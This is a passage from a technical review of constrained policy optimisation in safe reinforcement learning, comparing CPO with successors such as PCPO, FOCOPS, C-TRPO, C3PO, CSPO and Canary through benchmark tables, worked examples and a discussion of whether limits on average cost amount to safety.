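| CarGoal | 26.7 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 26.8 |

CPO met the limit in three of these tasks and exceeded it by 8 to 33 per cent in the other four. The excess was within the margin of error on Hopper, but not on PointGoal, CarButton or CarGoal. PPO-Lagrangian slightly exceeded the limit in three tasks, each time within the margin of error.

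The Lagrangian method was therefore still better at meeting the limit, but by a much smaller margin than in Safety Gym. It also no longer gave up most of its reward, although CPO still earned more than twice as much on Hopper. On CarGoal, the two methods earned almost the same reward. These figures do not support a general rule that CPO fails to enforce its limit or that Lagrangian agents are too cautious to be useful.

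### Operations problems

CPO has also had mixed results outside robotics. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight algorithms on industrial planning problems, such as managing stock, running power stations and scheduling maintenance. Cost measured broken constraints, such as an overfull store or a missed maintenance deadline, and the limit was again 25. They evaluated each trained agent over ten episodes.

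| Problem | CPO: cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost | Lowest cost of any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintenance scheduling | 29.6 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Maintenance with random failures | 7.9 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Power generation | 5.6 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Grid storage | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Blending | 190 | 190 | 180 |
| Production, shared resources | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Production, assigned equipment | 71 | 71 | 71 |

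CPO met the limit in four of the eight problems. TRPO-Lagrangian met it in five, and every other algorithm in fewer than four. CPO narrowly missed the limit in maintenance scheduling. No algorithm met it in the remaining three problems, where a small change in an action can make a whole schedule infeasible, so CPO's failures there reflect the difficulty of the problems more than a weakness in CPO.

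Ramanujam and colleagues place CPO among the algorithms with the most stable balance of reward and cost, along with TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, the first-order method from Zhang, Vuong and Ross. But CPO was never the best overall, and in seven of the eight problems another algorithm did at least as well on both reward and cost and better on one of them.

Because most of the problems have no randomness, an optimisation program can calculate the best possible result. In inventory management, CPO broke no constraints but earned 7,303, about 65 per cent of the maximum. A simple rule that ordered a fixed quantity whenever stock ran low earned 10,949. In power generation, CPO's operating costs were 20 per cent above the minimum, compared with 11 per cent for TRPO-Lagrangian.

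Results were similar in three further environments. CPO violated no constraints when planning new power stations or running a larger power network. It failed when scheduling a week of production at an air separation plant, with a constraint cost of 25,563. Every other algorithm also failed there, with constraint costs of at least 11,700.

### Changing environments

All these tests keep the rules of the environment fixed during training. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when they change. In one benchmark, a running robot loses a leg or has it restored every million steps and must keep its speed below 3.2 metres per second. In another, a robot arm must do a series of jobs without tipping over a coffee mug.

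Coursey and colleagues found that existing methods generally failed to stay safe while also remembering what they had learned earlier. This finding is about safe reinforcement learning as a whole rather than CPO in particular, but it bears on how far CPO's guarantee extends. Proposition 2 compares two policies in the same environment. If a robot loses a leg, the environment changes, and its current policy may break the limit before the algorithm makes any update.

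### Why the results differ

One difference between the 2017 experiments and Safety Gym is the amount of data used for each update. CPO had about 3,300 episodes per update in Point-Gather, but 30 for the Point and Car robots in Safety Gym and 60 for Doggo. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 50, an average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 9, more than a third of the limit of 25. Over 3,300 episodes, the standard error is below 1.

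Random layouts probably add to this problem, because some arrangements are much more dangerous than others. By contrast, the Circle task always has the same strip, and most of the operations problems are identical in every episode. But in maintenance scheduling, CPO's cost was lower when machines could fail at random than when they could not.

Batch size cannot explain the whole difference either. Belouadah and colleagues used 20,000 steps per update, fewer than Ray and colleagues, yet CPO finished much closer to its limit.

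Ray and colleagues also left out cost shaping, which had used a learned risk predictor to give the 2017 agents a safety margin. This probably raised CPO's violations. But the 2017 agents nearly met their limits even without shaping, so its absence is unlikely to explain the whole gap unless shaping matters far more on harder tasks.

The experiments also counted costs differently. Achiam and colleagues limited a discounted total, in which early costs count for more, while Safety Gym counts every step equally. In their Ant-Circle task, with a discount factor of 0.995, ten unsafe steps at the start of an episode add about as much to the total as 95 at the end. An agent could therefore spend most of the last 100 steps outside the strip and still meet its limit.

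In their 2026 robot tests, Belouadah and colleagues report the full cost of an episode, but they trained with a discount factor of 0.99. This gives later costs less weight in training, so an action whose harm comes much later can look safer than it is.

Differences in code may affect the results as much as differences in the tasks. Belouadah and colleagues used OmniSafe's CPO code, as did Ramanujam and colleagues. In that code, the violation and the cost gradient have mismatched units. Unless the researchers corrected for this, their agents would mostly have switched between TRPO steps and recovery steps. This rule is cruder than the one in the 2017 paper, but it can still hold the cost near the limit.

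The operations results are consistent with this. OnCRPO, another of the algorithms, deliberately switches between raising reward and reducing cost. Its rewards were within about 5 per cent of CPO's in all seven problems where CPO's reward was not zero. The mismatch should be milder in these problems than in robot tasks, because most of their episodes last only 24 to 31 steps. The similar rewards are a reason to treat OmniSafe results as tests of that implementation as well as of CPO's formula, although they do not prove that the mismatch is responsible.

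Tuning also affects the comparison. Ray and colleagues adjusted the settings by hand and warn that their results may not reflect the best each type of algorithm can do. Ramanujam and colleagues found CPO sensitive to its settings. Belouadah and colleagues chose one of CSPO's settings separately for the walking and navigation tasks but list the same CPO settings for both. The robot experiments used only three to ten seeds, so luck can also affect the rankings.

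Finally, an agent can break its limit many times during training and still end within it. The costs in the operations table describe only the trained agents, and the 2026 averages cover only the last fifth of training. Those averages also leave out the worst results because they discard the highest quarter of the values. Safety Gym's cost rate includes every step of training, but it is the same for a steady cost as for large swings with the same average.

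PPO-Lagrangian finished PointGoal with an average cost of 22, below the limit of 25, yet Belouadah and colleagues counted about 112 violations during its training. It took about seven epochs on average to return to the limit after each violation. They did not include CPO in this count, so we can't tell from their figures whether CPO is better at keeping an agent within its limit while it learns, which is what Achiam and colleagues designed it to do.

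## How have later algorithms changed CPO?

Later algorithms keep CPO's aim of limiting cost while the agent learns, but each replaces a problematic part of the update. Methods from 2020 dealt with updates that have no feasible step, heavy second-order computation, and penalty weights that swing too far. Newer methods mostly try to improve what happens when the agent nears or exceeds its cost limit.

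### Updates with no feasible step

When an agent is far over its limit, no step inside CPO's trust region reaches the limit, so CPO takes a recovery step that ignores the reward. Yang and colleagues avoid this in projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) by splitting every update in two. PCPO first takes the ordinary TRPO step, u, without regard to cost. If the predicted cost is then over the limit, it moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit:

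x = u − max(0, (c + bᵀu) / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) × H⁻¹b

As before, b is the gradient of the cost, c is the current cost return minus the limit, and H is the curvature of the KL divergence. This version measures "nearest" by KL divergence, while another uses the ordinary distance between parameters.

In the two-parameter example, the TRPO step is (0.2, 0), which raises the cost by 0.12. If the agent starts exactly at the cost limit, the projection changes the step to (0.128, −0.096). The new step has the same direction as CPO's but is a fifth shorter, so the surrogate gain is 0.128 instead of 0.16.

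PCPO does better when the agent starts 0.25 over the constraint limit. CPO's recovery step would lower the reward surrogate by 0.12 and leave the agent 0.05 over. PCPO's step, about (−0.02, −0.30), reaches the constraint limit in one update and lowers the reward surrogate by only 0.02. It does this by leaving the trust region, with a KL divergence of 0.044 against a KL limit of 0.02.

The guarantees reflect this longer step. From a feasible policy, PCPO has the same two bounds as CPO. From an infeasible policy, δ in both bounds becomes

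δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b)

In the example, this raises δ from 0.02 to 0.051 and both bounds by 60 per cent. The bound on the return also omits the reward the agent must give up to get back within its limit.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two of the robot tasks from the CPO paper and two traffic-management tasks with fairness constraints. On average, it had 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15 per cent more reward than the methods they compared it with.

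A later comparison supports the first result better than the second. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) tested ten algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. PCPO had less total violation than CPO during training on five tasks but earned less reward on seven. On HalfCheetah, where the agent must run without going too fast, PCPO's total violation was 93 per cent lower than CPO's and its reward was 57 per cent lower.

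### Second-order computation

CPO and PCPO both need H⁻¹b, which takes many products of H with a vector at every update. FOCOPS, which Zhang, Vuong and Ross introduced in 2020, needs only ordinary gradients. It first works out the best new policy as if every state had its own adjustable probabilities:

π*(a|s) is proportional to π(a|s) × exp( (A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) / λ )

π* makes actions with a high reward advantage more likely and actions with a high cost advantage less likely, with ν setting the weight on cost. A larger λ keeps π* closer to the old policy. FOCOPS then trains the network by reducing the KL divergence between its policy and π*.

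Suppose the factory arm moves fast half the time, which puts it exactly at its limit. A fast movement has reward and cost advantages of 0.5 each, and a careful one has −0.5 for both. With ν = 1, the two advantages cancel and the policy correctly stays where it is. With ν = 0.6 and λ = 1, the probability of a fast movement rises to about 60 per cent and the arm exceeds its limit.

With exact multipliers and advantages, π* solves CPO's update problem, so CPO's bounds apply to it. They don't necessarily apply to the network, which may be unable to match π*. In the two-state example, π* would go to B more often and take the bad action less often, but a policy with one shared parameter cannot do both.

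FOCOPS also has to find ν. In Belouadah and colleagues' runs, ν started at 1 and changed gradually with a learning rate of 0.01, so it could lag behind the cost, as in other Lagrangian methods. On PointGoal, FOCOPS took about 21 training epochs on average to bring the cost back to its limit after a violation, against 7 for PPO-Lagrangian, although the time varied widely between seeds. In Milosevic and colleagues' comparison, FOCOPS finished above the cost limit on five of the eight tasks.

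### Swings in the multiplier

The price in an ordinary Lagrangian method swings too far because it lags behind the cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel's PID method, also from 2020, adds two terms that respond sooner:

ν = max(0, K_P × c + K_I × (sum of all c so far) + K_D × (latest rise in c))

The first term, called proportional, responds to the current violation. The middle term, called integral, is the ordinary one. The last, called derivative, responds to a rising cost and is zero when the cost falls. The designer chooses the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D.

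In the two-parameter example with a learning rate of 0.01, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 reduces the peak violation from 2.9 to 0.55. The cost then returns towards the limit without dropping below it, but slowly, as the remaining violation takes about 66 updates to halve.

A derivative term can act even faster. The first update raises the cost by 0.12, so with K_D = 5 this term alone would set ν to 0.6, the correct value. But sampling error can also raise the measured cost by 0.12, and the method would respond the same way.

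The PID rule has no guarantee for individual updates, and the designer has to tune three gains. In the tests by Milosevic and colleagues, the PID version of PPO had 20 to 86 per cent less total violation during training than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks. However, it did much worse on reward in some navigation tasks. On PointGoal, it scored 6.1, while CPO scored 20.4 with a final cost of 28.2, slightly over the limit of 25.

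### A trust region that contains only safe policies

CPO's trust region does not depend on cost. The cost limit is a separate constraint that affects a step only when the step would otherwise cross it. An agent can therefore take full-sized steps straight towards the limit, and small estimation errors then push it over.

Milosevic and colleagues build the limit into the trust region. Their method, constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), replaces the KL condition with

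average KL + β × D ≤ δ

where D grows without bound as the new policy's cost approaches the limit. If the old policy's cost return is m below the limit and the new one's is m′ below it, one suitable choice is

D = m × ln(m/m′) − m + m′

D is zero when the cost does not change and infinite when m′ reaches zero, so no policy on the limit can satisfy the condition, however large δ is. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, an agent whose cost is 10 below the limit can raise it by at most 0.44 in one update. If the cost is only 1 below the limit, the maximum increase is 0.14.

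The parameter β controls how cautious the agent is. As β approaches zero, the update approaches CPO's. A large β rules out nearly all movement towards higher cost. The extra term affects only the size and direction of each step, so unlike a penalty added to the reward, it does not change which policy is best.

In practice, C-TRPO computes its step as TRPO does but adds a term to the curvature matrix:

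H + (β/m) × bbᵀ

This narrows the trust region in the direction of rising cost, and does so more strongly as m shrinks. The table applies this formula to the two-parameter example with β = 1, before any line search.

| Distance below the limit | CPO: surrogate gain | CPO: rise in cost | C-TRPO: surrogate gain | C-TRPO: rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.169 | 0.028 |
| 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.050 | 0.162 | 0.007 |
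| 0.01 | 0.166 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.001 |

When the policy is 0.25 from the cost limit, one CPO update covers almost half of the remaining distance, and at 0.05 it covers all of it. A C-TRPO update covers between 11 and 15 per cent each time, so the policy approaches the limit gradually. Compared with CPO, C-TRPO gives up some surrogate gain far from the limit and very little close to it.

### Which part of the guarantee survives sampling?

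Milosevic and colleagues prove that C-TRPO never breaks the limit in two idealised cases. In the first, the agent starts with a safe policy and solves the update exactly. An exact solution requires the true cost return of every candidate policy, which the agent could learn only by running each one.

In the second case, the policy changes continuously instead of in steps, and the gradients are exact. The policy then stays safe and converges to the best safe policy. This result requires a policy class that can represent every policy, such as a table with separate parameters for each state, so it does not apply to the two-state policy, which has only one parameter.

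The practical algorithm replaces the true change in cost with the cost surrogate, as CPO does, so its guarantees are close to CPO's. The bound on the fall in return is the same, although the formula in the paper looks smaller because Milosevic and colleagues multiply all returns by 1−γ. The bound on the error in the predicted cost is slightly lower than CPO's, by about 4 per cent in the first row of the table above, because D uses up part of δ and leaves less for the KL divergence.

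The two-state example shows how much is lost even when every estimate is exact. The cost limit is 0.015, δ is 0.01 and β is 1.

| Update | Step t | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 1 | 0.0129 | 0.0286 | −0.132 |
| C-TRPO with the cost surrogate | 0.75 | 0.0099 | 0.019 | −0.070 |
| C-TRPO with the true cost | 0.5 | 0.0070 | 0.011 | −0.027 |

C-TRPO stays within the limit when it uses the true cost, but exceeds it by 0.004, less than a third of CPO's overshoot, when it uses the surrogate. The practical version is therefore more cautious than CPO, but it no longer guarantees "only safe policies". The return falls in all three cases because a safe trust region does not correct for distribution shift in the reward.

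Since the agent can still leave the safe set, C-TRPO needs a recovery step like CPO's. It adds a rule that after a violation, the agent must reduce its cost to a threshold below the limit before pursuing reward again. In the experiments this threshold was 80 per cent of the limit, so an agent with a limit of 25 had to get down to 20. Without this gap, an agent could keep crossing back and forth over the limit.

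### C-TRPO in experiments

Milosevic and colleagues trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. To measure safety during training, they added up the amount by which the cost exceeded the limit at every iteration. The table compares this total violation for CPO and C-TRPO. The first four tasks limit a robot's speed, and in the others it must avoid unsafe areas or objects.

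| Task | CPO: return | C-TRPO: return | CPO: total violation | C-TRPO: total violation | C-TRPO: final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,107 | 3,099 | 1,324 | 244 | 18.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,824 | 2,834 | 1,142 | 105 | 20.0 |
| Hopper | 1,696 | 1,669 | 3,568 | 1,056 | 20.4 |
| Humanoid | 5,570 | 5,513 | 117 | 186 | 12.2 |
| RacecarCircle | 29.8 | 30.3 | 2,247 | 1,466 | 21.7 |
| PointGoal | 20.4 | 20.9 | 2,532 | 2,460 | 29.6 |
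| CarButton | 1.1 | 1.0 | 6,067 | 6,300 | 36.8 |
| PointPush | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2,701 | 2,626 | 27.1 |

C-TRPO cut total violation by 70 to 91 per cent on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its returns were almost the same as CPO's throughout. This is good evidence that an agent can be much safer during training without getting lower returns. But on PointGoal, CarButton and PointPush, total violation hardly changed, and C-TRPO still finished above the limit.

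Belouadah and colleagues found the same pattern in their own 2026 tests of C-TRPO. C-TRPO met the limit on all five tasks that restrict speed but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, with a cost of 34.8 on CarButton. It probably did better on the speed tasks because their cost is easier to predict. A robot's speed depends directly on its recent actions, while the cost of crossing a room depends on where the obstacles are.

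Most of C-TRPO's improvement over CPO comes from its new trust region. Milosevic and colleagues ran both algorithms with and without the rule about recovering to 80 per cent of the limit. The rule reduced violations for both, but C-TRPO without it had less total violation than CPO with it. The rule also slightly lowered C-TRPO's return.

C-TRPO needs no more computation than CPO, and adds two settings, β and the recovery threshold. On Ant, values of β up to 1 did not reduce the return, but higher values did. Milosevic and colleagues attribute the drop partly to noise, because they estimate D less reliably than the KL divergence.

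### A first-order successor

C-TRPO inherits the slow second-order computation of TRPO, and its update has no meaning for an agent that is already over the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, replace it with a penalty that anyone can add to PPO. The method, C3PO, subtracts

κ × max(0, L_C − min(m, wm))

from PPO's objective. L_C is the predicted rise in cost, m is again the distance below the limit, κ is the size of the penalty, and w is a fraction between 0 and 1.

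While the cost is below the limit, C3PO lets each update raise it by a fraction w of the remaining gap without a penalty. The experiments used w = 0.05. If the limit is 25 and the current cost is 15, the cost may rise by 0.5 in the next update and by 0.475 in the one after. An agent that uses the full allowance each time needs about 14 updates to close half of the gap and 45 to close nine tenths. Above the limit, the penalty applies until the predicted cost is back at the limit, so C3PO needs no separate recovery step.

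With w = 1, the penalty is the same as in P3O, an earlier method that lets the agent go straight to its limit. Milosevic and colleagues argue that approaching the limit gradually leads to better policies, because an agent that reaches it early may get stuck with a policy that is safe but earns little. The name comes from optimisation theory, where the central path is the route a solver follows through the interior of the permitted region as it gradually weakens a barrier at the edge.

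The theory supports the form of the penalty. If κ is at least as large as the correct Lagrange multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solutions as one with a hard limit on D. A suitable w then gives the same result as D whenever the predicted cost does not fall. These results assume exact quantities and a well-behaved problem. They concern the predicted cost and do not bound the true cost after an update.

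Milosevic and colleagues say they aim more for a safe final policy than for safety throughout training. They tested C3PO on the same eight tasks.

| Task | C3PO: return | C3PO: cost | C-TRPO: return | C-TRPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 | 15.0 | 3,019 | 13.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 | 13.3 | 2,841 | 12.1 |
| Hopper | 1,674 | 9.9 | 1,621 | 17.7 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 | 1.2 | 5,746 | 12.2 |
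| RacecarCircle | 25.9 | 5.0 | 29.5 | 20.2 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 37.9 | 19.3 | 23.3 |
| CarButton | 2.3 | 53.4 | 1.1 | 34.0 |
| PointPush | 4.5 | 20.2 | 1.0 | 25.3 |

C3PO met the cost limit on six tasks. Its reward was higher than C-TRPO's on three of them and lower on the other three, so the results do not show that its simpler way of following the central path also improves reward. On Humanoid and RacecarCircle, it left most of the allowed cost unused and got a lower reward.

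On PointGoal and CarButton, C3PO earned more reward but finished far over the cost limit of 25, with more than twice that cost on CarButton. κ may have been too small for these tasks. The theorem requires κ to be at least the correct multiplier, which nobody knows in advance, and with a smaller κ an agent can do better by exceeding the limit and accepting the penalty. P3O, which has the same penalty once the agent is over the limit, also exceeded the limit on CarButton, with a cost of 40.9.

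### Correcting violations at the right strength

Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO), by Belouadah and colleagues, is a Lagrangian version of PPO that adds a correction only while the agent is violating a constraint.

The correction depends on how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters. The shortest step that should bring the agent back to its limit has length c/‖b‖, where ‖b‖ is the length of the cost gradient, so the step is shorter where the cost is steeper. An ordinary Lagrangian method instead scales the gradient by a multiplier, so it takes a longer step where the cost is steeper. If the gradient doubles, the same multiplier lowers the predicted cost by four times as much, which can take the cost far below the limit.

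CSPO corrects this by adding a term to the ordinary multiplier, ν:

price of cost = ν + α × max(0, c) / ‖b‖²

The setting α is the fraction of the violation that the extra term is meant to remove. If the agent is 0.1 over its limit and α is 0.3, a cost gradient of length 1 gives a step of length 0.03, which should reduce the cost by 0.03. With a gradient of length 2, the step is half as long and the expected reduction is the same. The actual reduction also depends on the learning rate and on the reward gradient, which may increase the cost.

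CPO already accounts for steepness by dividing by bᵀH⁻¹b in its formula for the multiplier. CSPO uses a simpler form of this idea in a first-order method and keeps the ordinary multiplier to track past violations. Belouadah and colleagues also smooth the steepness estimate over several updates and restrict it to a fixed range, because single-batch estimates are noisy.

The theory behind CSPO covers the final policy more than the training that leads to it. The correction is zero for any policy within the limit, so it does not change which policies satisfy the standard conditions for an optimum. Under smoothness assumptions, CSPO also approaches such a policy, but the bound on the number of steps grows with the sixth power of the required precision, so ten times the precision multiplies the bound by a million.

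Belouadah and colleagues prove that a single update reduces the violation if the step is small enough and the violation is above a threshold. The threshold is roughly proportional to 1/α, so it is almost three times as high for α = 0.3 as for α = 0.85. Below the threshold, the effect of the reward can outweigh the correction. CSPO has no equivalent of CPO's bounds on how far the cost can overshoot or the return can fall in one update.

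Its experimental results are stronger. The table gives the return and cost over the last 100 epochs of training on all nine tasks, with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | CSPO: return | CSPO: cost | C-TRPO: return | C-TRPO: cost | PPO with PID: return | PPO with PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 | 24.5 | 3,043 | 18.0 | 3,190 | 25.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 | 18.0 | 5,451 | 15.9 | 6,417 | 26.4 |
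| HalfCheetah | 2,008 | 15.5 | 2,749 | 15.3 | 2,798 | 24.2 |
| Hopper | 1,692 | 7.1 | 1,597 | 23.2 | 1,579 | 21.4 |
| Swimmer | 91 | 4.8 | 68 | 16.5 | 67 | 24.7 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 23.7 | 19.3 | 24.8 | 6.4 | 25.1 |
| PointButton | 10.2 | 24.4 | 6.5 | 28.9 | 1.4 | 24.0 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 28.3 | 6.2 | 24.6 |
| CarButton | 0.70 | 23.4 | 0.65 | 34.8 | −1.36 | 32.7 |

CSPO met the cost limit on every task. On the four navigation tasks where C-TRPO struggled, CSPO had the highest return of any method that met the limit. Its one clear weakness was HalfCheetah, where its return was 27 per cent lower than C-TRPO's at almost the same cost. The result on Swimmer is uncertain because the margin of error on CSPO's return is more than half the return.

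CSPO also returned to its limit faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks. On PointGoal, it took an average of 3.1 epochs instead of 7.1 and had about 66 violations instead of 112. But it did not have fewer violations on every task. On PointButton, CSPO had 104 and PPO-Lagrangian had 83, and on Ant the two had about the same number.

Belouadah and colleagues found that, on Humanoid, CSPO took 2.3 epochs to recover from violations that began where the cost was shallow and 6.2 epochs from those that began where it was steep. CSPO is designed to correct cautiously where the cost is steep, to avoid overshooting and losing reward, so the agent stays over its limit for longer.

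It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the steepness term. Belouadah and colleagues infer the term's value by comparing CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian and with APPO, an earlier method that adds a penalty on the square of the violation. APPO came close on some tasks, with a return of 23.1 on PointGoal against CSPO's 23.8, and it recovered faster than CSPO on three of the nine tasks. But APPO's penalty can also start before the agent reaches its limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the steepness term.

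The right value of α depends on the task. The experiments used 0.85 for tasks that restrict speed and 0.3 for navigation. Belouadah and colleagues also tried setting α automatically to the violation divided by the limit, so that a cost of 30 with a limit of 25 gives 0.2. This was about as safe as a well-chosen fixed value but did not consistently improve the reward.

### Dependence on estimated costs

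All these algorithms must estimate the cost and its gradient from data, but their guarantees do not account for sampling error. Milosevic and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on C-TRPO by adding random noise to its predictions of future cost on Ant. Total constraint violation rose with the noise, and final reward fell slightly at one noise level. Belouadah and colleagues warn that CSPO's steepness estimate may become unreliable when costs are rare or change abruptly.

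The errors can be large compared with the adjustments that these methods make. With a standard deviation of 50 between episodes, the average cost over the 20 episodes per update that Belouadah and colleagues used has a standard error of about 11. At a cost of 15 and a limit of 25, C3PO is meant to keep the next rise in cost below 0.5, but an estimate of the current cost from a batch of this size could easily be off by 10.

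Rare costs are even harder to handle. In the two-state example, an agent that estimates costs from a single batch of 1,000 states will usually measure a cost and a cost gradient of zero. PCPO then has nothing to project, C-TRPO's extra term disappears, and FOCOPS chooses its target policy by reward alone. C3PO's penalty and CSPO's correction stay at zero, and a PID controller lowers its Lagrange multiplier or leaves it at zero. Like CPO, each method can then make the bad action more common, and will respond only once a later batch happens to include that action.

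## Is a limit on average cost the same as safety?

A limit on average cost is a weaker condition than safety. A policy can meet the limit and still cause rare disasters, and the limit covers only the harms that the cost signal counts. Limiting costs separately from the reward still makes sense, and later methods do so using a stricter measure than the average.

### The case for separate limits

Ray and colleagues argue that a designer should use a reward to describe the task and limits on cost to describe safety. They take this idea from safety engineering, where making a system safer means keeping it away from circumstances that lead to harm. A penalty in the reward is less reliable, as the factory arm example showed.

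They also reject definitions of safety that consider only the return, such as steady improvement. If the factory arm moves fast a little more often after every update, its return climbs steadily from 10 to 20, but its wear climbs from 0 to 10. They don't accept that an agent is safe whenever it can undo its mistakes either, because that rule would also forbid irreversible good actions.

Another argument for limits is that safety requirements usually have a threshold below which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for wear on a machine but less so for injuries, because each injury avoided matters.

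### When the cost signal is wrong

The designer still has to specify the cost. If the cost function omits a harm, the agent can cause that harm and still stay within its limit. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints are therefore "simply moving the alignment problem around", where alignment means getting an agent to behave as its user intends.

The easier Goal tasks in Safety Gym include a vase, but hitting it has no cost, so an agent could hit it in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. The designers left the vase out of the cost on purpose, but the results would look the same if they had forgotten it.

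Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost. They conjecture, but did not test, that rules about what not to do are easier to learn when they are separate from the goal.

Later work on language models tested part of this reply. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collects separate human judgements of how helpful and how harmful responses are, and trains a cost model on the harmfulness judgements. This shows that people can supply a cost signal without writing a formula, but the learned signal contains errors.

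*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) identifies two such errors. The cost model learns from rankings that show only which of two responses is more harmful, so it can give a safe response an unsafe score because another safe response is slightly better. This can happen with as few as five responses. The model also gives too much weight to certain keywords and too little to meaning. A replacement trained on responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" was about eight times as efficient at identifying unsafe responses.

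These results partly support the reply, because the researchers could find and repair faults in the cost model separately from the reward. But they don't fully answer the objection, since an agent can obey its limit and still be unsafe if the cost signal is inaccurate.

### What an average permits

Suppose the cost signal is perfect. One policy has a cost of 1 in every episode. Another has no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one.

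| Measure | Cost of 1 every time | Cost of 100 once in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 9.9 |
| Chance of a cost above 25 | 0 | 1% |
| Average of the worst tenth of episodes | 1 | 10 |
| Average of the worst hundredth | 1 | 100 |

CPO's constraint depends only on average cost, so it treats the two policies as equally safe. If the second earns slightly more reward, CPO's objective favours it. A batch of 30 episodes from the second policy also has a 74 per cent chance of containing no costly episodes.

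A language model's very safe responses can also offset its unsafe ones in the average, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation". The paper counts a response as safe if its cost is zero or less. A very safe response with a cost of −5 and an unsafe one with a cost of +4 average −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero.

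Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the gap for trained robots. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The table gives their results for PointGoal, with a cost limit of 25 and three or four training runs per algorithm.

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average of the worst tenth |
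|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO was the only algorithm to meet the limit on average, but the average does not show that some of its episodes had more than five times the permitted cost. The worst tenth of episodes contributed 13.9 to the average cost of 19, while the other nine tenths averaged less than 6.

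The comparison is less informative about CPO's general quality because the agents trained for a million steps, a tenth as many as in Belouadah and colleagues' tests, where CPO's return on PointGoal was 22.6. Tetteh and Fleming also removed the randomness from each policy before testing it, so the tested policy was not quite the one the algorithm had constrained.

### Limiting the chance of a high cost

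Constraints need not apply to averages. A designer can instead require that the total cost of an episode exceed d with a probability of at most p. Tangri and Calliess built this requirement into CPO with an algorithm called Canary, which relies on Cantelli's inequality:

P(C ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²)

If the cost C of an episode has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for any positive λ the chance that C reaches μ + λ is at most σ²/(σ² + λ²). For example, if the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 5 and the limit is 25, then λ is 15 and the chance of reaching the limit is at most 25/(25 + 225) = 10 per cent. This bound holds for any distribution of costs, and no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter.

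Requiring the right-hand side to be at most p gives the condition

μ + σ√(1/p − 1) ≤ d

With p = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough. The policy with a rare cost of 100 fails this test at a limit of 25, because 1 + 7 × 9.95 is about 71. But its chance of exceeding the limit is 1 per cent, so it meets the requirement that Canary is meant to enforce.

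Canary's conservatism is useful here. A limit on probability does not depend on how large a violation is, so it would still accept the policy if the rare cost were 2,000. The average would then be 20, which is also within the limit on average cost. Cantelli's condition rejects such a policy because a large cost raises the variance.

To estimate the variance of an episode's total cost within CPO's framework, Canary needs per-step costs that add up to the square of that total. Without discounting, each step's contribution is c² + 2yc, where c is the cost of the step and y is the total before it. Three steps with a cost of 1 contribute 1, 3 and 5, which sum to 3² = 9. An unsafe step therefore counts for more in an episode whose total is already high, and the agent's state must include y. Canary then solves an update like CPO's, with one constraint from Cantelli's inequality and another on the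 mean.

A simpler method would count the episodes that exceed the limit, but at a violation rate of 2 per cent, only about two episodes in a batch of 100 would provide any information. CVaR estimates have the same weakness, and *BCPPO* (2026) notes that their gradients become noisier further into the tail. Canary uses every episode with some cost, which is a large advantage when small costs are common but no advantage when nearly every episode has no cost, as with the rare cost of 100.

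Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three tasks with p = 0.02 and 30 seeds. In EcoAnt, a walking robot has a limited battery. PointGoal is a version of the navigation task with a limit of 100, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares. They compared Canary with a version of CPO that limits CVaR and another that counts violations. The table gives averages over the second half of training.

| Task | Canary: episodes over limit | Canary: reward | CVaR version: episodes over limit | CVaR version: reward | Counting version: episodes over limit | Counting version: reward |
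|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2% | 81 | 3.8% | 123 | 3.0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 6.0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | 1.6% | 0.67 | 2.0% | 0.93 | 4.1% | 0.96 |

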